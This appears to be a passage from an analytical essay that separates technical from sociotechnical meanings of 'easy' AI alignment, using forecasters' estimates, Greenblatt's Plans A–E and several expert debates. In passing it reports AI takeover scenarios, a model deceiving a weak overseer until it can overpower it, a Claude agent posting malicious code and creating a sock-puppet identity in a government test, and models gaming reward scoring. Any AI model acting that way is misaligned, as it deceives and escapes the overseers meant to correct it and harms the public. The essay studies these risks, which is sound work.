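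The claim that structural risks matter more in an easy world makes sense on the technical definition, where an easier problem removes one danger and leaves the others in place. On the sociotechnical definition, the claim nearly contradicts itself, because an easy world has few obstacles of any kind to a safe outcome, and reckless rivals, weak institutions and malicious users all count as obstacles.

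Structural risks could still account for most of a very small total, so the claim isn't quite a contradiction. If the total risk were 1 percent, structural risks might make up 0.8 percentage points of it. But Martin's advice would no longer follow, since there would be little reason to move resources towards a risk of 0.8 percent.

Martin's premise also fits the fixed-conduct reading better than the responsive one. If alignment were easy, more people could build powerful systems that did what they wanted, including people who wanted to cause harm, but careful companies could also train their systems more reliably to refuse dangerous requests. The risk of misuse could therefore rise or fall as alignment became easier, although it would probably still make up a larger share of the total. Martin himself takes conduct into account for worlds of intermediate difficulty, where he recommends that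 governments give the leading projects enough time to apply their solutions and then use them to reduce the danger from other systems.

### Adding up the possible worlds

Carlsmith combines the technical facts with people's response to them in a sum. For each possible problem profile, we multiply the probability that we face it by the probability that we avoid failure if we do. Adding the results gives the overall chance of avoiding failure:

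P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure | profile).

The second factor covers what developers would do given those facts, so the sum follows the responsive reading. The sum also shows what we lose by reporting only the total. Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, simplify the possible profiles to an easy one and a hard one.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is easy (%) | 50 | 80 |
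| Chance of avoiding failure if it is easy (%) | 90 | 70 |
| Chance of avoiding failure if it is hard (%) | 30 | 20 |
| Overall chance of avoiding failure (%) | 60 | 60 |

Ada and Ben give the same total, but if they learned that alignment is easy, Ada's estimate would rise to 90 percent and Ben's only to 70 percent, because Ben expects people to make more mistakes with an easy problem. A law that guaranteed success in the easy world would add 5 points to Ada's total and 24 points to Ben's.

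A single estimate of the chance of avoiding failure can also hide changes of mind. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Five years earlier, Shlegeris had thought that solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights. Shlegeris now knows of about 40 measures that could remove much of the problem, none of which seem very hard, but has also "updated drastically downward" on how many of them companies have the time or appetite to carry out. The first change raises the estimate and the second lowers it, so someone who heard only the estimate might think that Shlegeris had hardly changed position.

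Carlsmith sometimes simplifies his account to one scale of hardness and one of competence. He notes that this leaves out how a strategy, such as concentrating on models' internal workings, may suit one problem profile better than another. He wants people to improve competence wherever it most raises the overall chance of avoiding failure, rather than try to guarantee safety in every possible world. That can still favour work on very hard worlds. By Ada's figures, raising the chance of avoiding failure in the hard world from 30 to 40 percent would add 5 points to the overall chance, as much as the law that guaranteed success in the easy world.

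### Varying the effort instead of the problem

Greenblatt's 2025 plans, labelled A to E, vary how hard the world tries to prevent misaligned AI from taking over and hold the technical problem fixed. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes Plan A as a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, and Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and about 7 percent under Plan A.

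In July 2026, Greenblatt and five co-authors developed the plans further in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It recommends a version of Plan A in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement. The risks in the last column come from his estimates of how likely each plan is to avoid a takeover, as reported in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

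| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries verify an international slowdown and make research public | About 6 years | 28 |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50 |
| C+ | Domestic regulation buys some time | About 1.5 years | 55 |
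| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60 |
| D | Developers race, with at least 1 percent of resources going to safety | About 1 year | 75 |

Plan E covers worlds where developers devote less than 1 percent of their resources to safety. Lifland considers it even worse than Plan D.

Lifland assumes that people attempt every plan from early 2029, and he takes a median over better and worse ways of carrying each one out. Plan A includes a million years of safety researchers' labour and Plan D includes 200, but the facts about how AI systems learn, and his uncertainty about them, are the same for every plan. He is not confident in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

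Greenblatt's more recent estimate for Plan D is still about 45 percent, but the one for Plan A has risen to about 19 percent. The essay on political will notes that the larger reduction in risk, to 7 percent, requires a nearly ideal Plan A. The newer estimate may assume a less perfect agreement, so the increase doesn't show that Greenblatt now thinks alignment is harder. Hamamoto also reports that Greenblatt estimates about 20 percent for Plan C, hardly more than for Plan A. Those two figures come from different parts of *AI 2040* and may not assume equally good execution, so they are poor evidence that an international agreement would reduce risk by only one percentage point.

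We can use the estimates for Plans A and D to divide the possible worlds into three groups, if we assume that Plan A works in every world where Plan D would.

| Estimate | Safe even under Plan D (%) | Safe under Plan A but not Plan D (%) | Takeover even under Plan A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 55 | 38 | 7 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| Lifland, 2026 | 25 | 47 | 28 |

Someone who says alignment is easy might mean that our world is in the first group, where little more than present effort is enough. Or they might include the second group, where safety is achievable but takes an international agreement. By Greenblatt's 2025 figures, the chance that alignment is "easy" is 55 percent in the first sense and 93 percent in the second. Neither figure is quite the chance that alignment is technically easy, because some worlds might be safe under Plan D only after a great deal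 of engineering, and others might need even more effort than Plan A.

The assumption behind the table could also be false. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, worries most that the agreement would move too slowly and fall apart. If that led to a more dangerous race, Plan A could fail in some worlds where Plan D would have succeeded.

The essay on political will objects that the framework treats political will as fixed, although people can change it. Each plan does take a level of will as given, but anyone who wants to change it needs estimates like these to know how much the change would reduce risk. If a campaign shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the risk of takeover would fall by 0.38 percentage points on Greenblatt's earlier figures and 0.26 on the later ones. The essay discloses that its author has an interest in the answer, because the author's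 think tank does this kind of campaigning.

Supposing that governments adopt Plan A is also different from learning that they have. Governments would probably be more willing to agree if AI systems had already misbehaved in alarming ways, so news of an agreement would be some evidence that alignment is hard. Someone who had accepted Greenblatt's 19 percent might reasonably raise that figure on hearing the news, even while believing that the agreement had made everyone safer.

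Plan A could change what governments believe about alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts the plan would work as written. Soares expects people working on alignment with help from AI systems to reach wrong answers. But the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to adopt Plan S, a complete shutdown of frontier development, which Soares thinks has a chance of succeeding.

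*AI 2040* recommends Plan A over Plan S mainly because its authors expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, leaving less progress on alignment than a slowdown would. Hamamoto explains that they think the choice depends on how long a US-China agreement would last and how hard alignment is. Two people who agree that alignment is very hard could therefore choose different plans if they disagree about how long the agreement would last.

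## How optimists and pessimists talk past each other, and where they really disagree

Suppose four people each estimate the chance that researchers will find a working alignment method in time and the chance that developers will then use it wherever safety requires it. They also say how likely alignment is to be "easy".

| | Method found in time (%) | Used wherever needed, if found (%) | Reported chance that alignment is easy (%) |
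|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Dan | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Eva | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Finn | 100 | 40 | 40 |

Cleo and Dan have the same beliefs, but only Dan's definition of "easy" includes adoption, so if they argued about whose figure is right, they would be arguing about what "easy" means.

Dan, Eva and Finn report the same figure for different reasons, and Eva and Finn would disagree about what a donor should fund. Suppose the donor can fund either research that raises the chance of finding a method by 10 percentage points or a campaign that raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. By Eva's estimates, the research adds 10 points to the chance of a safe outcome and the campaign adds nothing, because she already expects everyone to use whatever works. By Finn's estimates, the campaign adds 10 points and the research adds nothing. By Dan's estimates, the research adds 5 points and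 the campaign adds 8.

People who argue about alignment in public rarely give both probabilities, so it takes some work to find out which one they disagree about.

### Christiano and Alfour on the race to the bottom

In December 2022, Christiano, by then at the Alignment Research Center, debated alignment on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, another AI safety organization. Alfour was more pessimistic. He thought that developers were in a race to the bottom, that alignment was hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and that the race left little time to get better at this.

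Christiano asked what Alfour meant by the race, and whether he expected developers to invest too little in alignment, to refuse to slow down when they should, or something else. Alfour answered that his biggest worry was turning money into useful work, since funders can't easily tell good alignment research from bad. Christiano didn't see what that had to do with a race. He said developers might spend 30 percent of their resources on alignment and get little for it, and that a race would matter mostly if it lowered that percentage or made developers carry on despite signs of trouble. Alfour agreed. Of Alfour's reasons, the one that had sounded most like competition was largely technical, because he thought alignment research was hard to do well on any budget.

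Their spending forecasts still differed. Christiano expected 5 to 50 percent of total investment to go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent. But Christiano was counting work that he himself would call alignment, and he predicted that Alfour would say of the same spending, "that's not real alignment". Alfour said this was the point he had been trying to make. He also found it hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations.

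Both forecasts could come true at the same company. Suppose it invests $10 billion, of which $2 billion goes to work that Christiano would count as alignment, such as using AI assistants to help people supervise other AI systems. If Alfour accepts only a fifth of that work, alignment's share of the investment is 20 percent by Christiano's count and 4 percent by Alfour's. The company's accounts could not show who was right, because Alfour leaves out work he expects to fail, and whether it fails depends on facts about AI.

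Christiano and Alfour hardly disagreed about delay. Christiano expected concern about safety to slow developers by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario where things looked bad. Alfour accepted this, largely because the leading companies were worried themselves. In the nine-month case, a delay of three to six months would be too short to use the method, but one to two years would be enough.

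They did disagree about what would persuade developers to wait. Christiano expected alarming experiments, such as one in which a model behaves well under a weak overseer until it can overpower the overseer, and then does so without any earlier failed attempts. He thought such results would persuade the leading companies to wait if tests also showed that a takeover had some chance of success. Alfour expected people to dismiss anything that happened in a laboratory, and he expected a dangerous system in the real world to wait until it was likely to win. This disagreement is about the second probability, and it would remain under any definition.

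Later events slightly favour Alfour. In November 2026 Christiano described a British government test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site and then created a second identity to vouch for it, as the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but that is half the shortest delay Christiano had forecast, and no incident prompted it. The test also fell well short of the experiments he had in mind, so it doesn't refute him.

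Most of the 2022 debate was about a question that would arise even with only one developer. Christiano described training an AI to make plans while an AI supervisor, built from the same model and learning from the same data, helps people judge them. Alfour imagined a planner that learns to plan years ahead while its supervisor can judge plans only a day ahead. Christiano replied that whatever taught the planner to look further ahead should teach the supervisor too, and asked for a mechanism that would help one but not the other.

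Alfour's deeper fear was that a well-aligned model would become part of a larger system, made up of the model, its notes and its tools, that nobody had aligned. Christiano thought that this only moved the problem to the next system, and that if people can align the first system, it can help align whatever it builds or joins. They agreed that this might be their main disagreement, but ran out of time to discuss it further. If "alignment" referred only to the model, Alfour's fear could be classed as a separate problem, but he would be just as worried about it.

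### Whether AI is easy to control

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent. Their reasons are mostly technical. Developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. They can also reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. If a model were secretly planning to kill its user, Belrose and Pope argue, training would tend to dismantle the plan and reuse its circuitry to improve performance.

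Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), separates the narrow question of whether control has an easy technical solution from the broader question of whether AI will take over. He considers a catastrophic takeover likely even if such a solution exists, because people might not use it. He therefore doesn't object to the technical definition, but he denies that technical ease would make the risk small.

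If safety needs both a working method and its use, the 1 percent figure requires the two probabilities to multiply to at least 0.99, so neither can be lower than 99 percent. Most of the essay argues that a working method is likely, while Byrnes questions whether it would be used. The requirement is looser if humanity could often survive without one or the other. The figure also concerns extinction, while Byrnes writes about takeover, which some people might survive.

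Byrnes mentions competition, but his pessimism is mainly about whether people will be willing to build safe AI, and many of his reasons have little to do with competition. Some people will want an AI that single-mindedly pursues money or victory in a war. Others will think it unethical to make only AIs that serve people, won't believe that a catastrophe can happen, or will be curious to see what an unrestrained AI does. A few would welcome humanity's replacement. Lowering the alignment tax would not change most of these people's minds, since they aren't avoiding alignment methods to save time or money.

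Byrnes expects closely supervised AIs and uncontrolled ones to exist side by side, and thinks the outcome will depend on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence, among other things. This affects what "wherever needed" means in the second probability. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) argues that we are only as safe as the least safe model, which would mean that every developer has to use the method. If six developers each independently have an 89 percent chance of using it, someone who agrees with Gleave would put the probability at 0.89^6, or about 50 percent. Someone who thinks the leading developer's aligned systems could contain all the others would require only the leader to use the method, and would say 89 percent. The two expect the same conduct from every developer but disagree about attack and defence, which a reader couldn't tell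 from the figures alone.

Byrnes also has a different kind of AI in mind than Belrose and Pope, who take their evidence from large language models. Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to learn more like brains, changing their own parameters while they think. An experiment on such a system would alter it, so developers could not simply repeat the experiment. For future AI trained much like current language models, Byrnes finds many of the optimistic arguments plausible, and many of the pessimistic ones too. Much of the technical dispute is therefore about which kind of AI developers will build, and the two sides could agree about each kind but still make very different forecasts.

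Optimists and pessimists can also talk past each other when it is unclear how capable the systems they are discussing are. In a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, one reader could not tell whether Belrose and Pope meant systems much smarter than the smartest humans, which were the ones the reader feared most. The reader was "very optimistic" about language models not much smarter than people.

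### What Hubinger and Leike leave out

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) and Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) differ more in mood than in terminology, since both use the technical definition. Hubinger and Leike both think that Anthropic's recent models are fairly well aligned, and that the hard part begins when people can no longer follow what a model is doing. They also both want AI systems to take over much of the alignment research.

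Leike and Hubinger mainly disagree about whether the hard problems will arise only after people have an aligned automated alignment researcher. Leike still wants people to align only that researcher, and expects them to be able to read and understand its work because it would be at about human level. Hubinger calls this a very good plan, but he isn't sure the hard problems will come that late. Aligning the automated researcher might require solving some of them first, for instance if models learn to hide bad motives before they become good at research. This disagreement is about AI, so it would remain even if one of them adopted the other's definition.

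Hubinger also gives numbers. At the start of 2024 he described three ways in which a model might become misaligned, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

- 5 to 10 percent for pretraining.
- 10 to 15 percent for later training that accidentally favours a misaligned persona.
- 20 to 25 percent for extensive training on long tasks in the world, such as running a business, which rewards gathering resources and influence.

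He has since lowered the figure for pretraining to between 1 and 5 percent. If the three problems were independent, his original figures would imply a 32 to 43 percent chance that at least one was catastrophic. It isn't clear whether he means catastrophic if nobody tried to fix the problem, or catastrophic even after developers had done their best. An estimate of the second kind already includes an assumption about how much developers will do.

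Hubinger treats competition mainly as a limit on time. Automated researchers may need a while to work out the hard parts, and "we might not have that time if we're locked in a race". He also says he doesn't expect failure in a steam-engine world, which is an estimate of the second probability, but he offers little argument for it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes that estimate, arguing that governments and developers don't yet take extinction seriously enough.

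Leike doesn't discuss whether competitors will accept the alignment tax. He warns that alignment, though solvable, has not yet been solved, and that AI research may speed up so much that little time remains, but he writes mainly about work that researchers still have to do. One reader objected that the major companies "cannot help but race ahead" and take shortcuts.

Some of Leike's evidence does bear on whether companies will adopt alignment techniques. Anthropic audits models by having one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving. In these audits, OpenAI's and Google's models became more aligned at around the same time as Anthropic's, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that rival companies will adopt alignment techniques when they are easy to adopt and customers like the results, but it is weak evidence that those companies would accept a nine-month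 delay. Leike also points out that making an equally capable but malicious version of Claude would be fairly easy, so techniques that a careful developer can easily adopt don't stop one who means harm.

### Christiano's forecasts of takeover

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His 2018 definition of alignment covered only a system's motives, but a takeover depends on much more. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by "takeover" he meant a situation in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots", and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but perhaps not everyone.

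Christiano gave several estimates that month. The table combines those that Wells reports with others from Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, and from an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*.

| Outcome | Assumed conduct | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within three years | Developers go as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
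| Takeover within three years | Governments act to slow development | Still "exceptionally high" |
| Takeover within one year | Not specified | About 10 percent |
| Takeover within one year | Full speed, with no precautions that would cause much delay | Significantly more than 10 percent |
| Superintelligence within one year | No slowing | About one in three |
| Misalignment disrupts ordinary life within one year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Not specified | Perhaps 20 percent |

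Like Greenblatt's estimates for his different plans, most of these estimates depend on how hard people try. The coin flip assumes that developers take the fastest and easiest route, so it doesn't measure technical difficulty. Wilkins opens by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds we get over the next year or so, but Wells says those odds cover three years of development at full speed. The estimates of 10 and 20 percent needn't conflict, because the higher one includes harm short of a takeover.

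On the technical side, Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for real help, and that models are learning to game the scoring. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The chance that at least one approach works could be higher, depending on whether they tend to succeed or fail together. If three approaches each had a 40 percent chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 78 percent (1 − 0.6³) if they were independent, but only 40 percent if they all succeeded or failed together. Christiano also hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve, which could raise either figure.

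He now says much more about rivals. He once asked Alfour what a race to the bottom meant, but he has himself warned of a "race to the bottom among AI developers", driven by the belief that someone else will go ahead anyway. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that he considers it particularly dangerous if the United States concludes that further development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained the technology. The United States would then have to either keep developing technology it thought dangerous or stop while the adversary continued.

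This is why Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate that better security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Without it, a company that slowed down for safety could have its work stolen by someone who had not slowed down. In the race model, theft would shrink the lead just when the leader needed it to absorb the alignment tax.

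He is recommending such a pause, not predicting it, and it could be longer than the three to six months he forecast in 2022. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

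He has become more worried partly because progress has sped up. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Faster progress affects both probabilities because it gives researchers less time to find a method and developers less time to adopt one. A forecaster could therefore become much more pessimistic without changing their mind about how hard the problem is or how responsible the companies are. Under a definition like Yudkowsky's, which counts the shortage of time as part of the difficulty, alignment would still have become harder.

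### What surveys have asked

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered the technical side of alignment, so they are a poor measure of how common each kind of disagreement is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) summarized for researchers the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would carry out a request to the letter even where that was not what people wanted. It then asked whether this was an important problem, how valuable it was to work on today, and how hard it was "compared to other problems in AI". Thirty-six percent called it harder than other problems and 21 percent much harder.

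This wording fits the technical definition, and it doesn't mention costs, rivals or adoption. It compares alignment with AI's other problems, whereas Carlsmith compares safe systems with tempting unsafe ones. A researcher who thought AI's other problems would be solved within a year could call alignment harder and still expect a solution soon. Most respondents called alignment important and hard, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

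A smaller survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), looked for the causes of disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

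Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that we can always switch off. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Only one of the nine statements concerned the cost of safety work, and it did little to separate the professions:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
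|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry respondents were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time but the most likely to think the risks were overstated. The averages for safety researchers are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, so these averages are very weak evidence about the profession. The statement about slowing progress also combines two claims, so someone who thought safety work slowed progress a great deal but was worth the delay would not know how to answer.

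The survey had no statement about whether developers would use a safety method if their rivals did not, so two people with identical views of AI and opposite views of competition could have given the same nine answers. The survey can show that experts disagree about whether AI is like a tool or an agent, but it can't show that this explains more of their disagreement than their views of competition do.

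Some respondents may never have encountered the arguments. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar things, such as their own survival. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field sensibly concludes that people should explain the basic concepts before arguing about risk. But the correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them.

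### A test for verbal disputes

We can find out whether a dispute is verbal by asking each side for the two probabilities separately. The two sides first have to agree on which outcome they are estimating, by what date, and for what kind of system, or they will repeat the misunderstandings about takeover, extinction and language models. If Cleo and Dan answer separately for each probability, they will find that they disagree only about the word "easy". Eva and Finn will find that they disagree about the probabilities themselves, even though they both started with 40 percent.

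We can't work out the components of someone's estimate of AI catastrophe from the total, because many combinations would fit it equally well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability into four components and suggests values that fit well-known researchers' totals, including about 50 percent for both Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, but it describes these values as rough guesses.

Discussion can also resolve much of a disagreement. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated a choice that depends heavily on the two probabilities. They exchanged private statements and revised them in response to each other until both were ready to publish. By then, their positions had "converged a lot". A public argument, where nobody can quietly revise an earlier statement, might have gone differently.

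Even with separate probabilities, the test can make a verbal difference look like a real one, because people may disagree about what counts as a working method. Suppose Eva and Finn both think the best method found in time has a 40 percent chance of delaying a system by one day and a 60 percent chance of delaying it by five years. They also agree that every developer would accept a delay of one day and that none would accept five years. Finn counts any method that works, however slow, so he gives 100 percent for finding one and 40 percent for its use. Eva counts only methods that developers would accept, so she gives 40 percent for finding one and 100 percent for its use. The same answers seemed to put them on opposite sides of the donor's choice earlier, but here their beliefs are identical.

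The test therefore has to specify the alignment tax. We can ask Eva and Finn how likely researchers are to find a method that delays a system by at most a day, by at most nine months, or by any length of time, and how likely developers are to use the best method available in each case. If they still gave different answers, they would really disagree, either about how quick a method researchers can find or about how long developers would wait.
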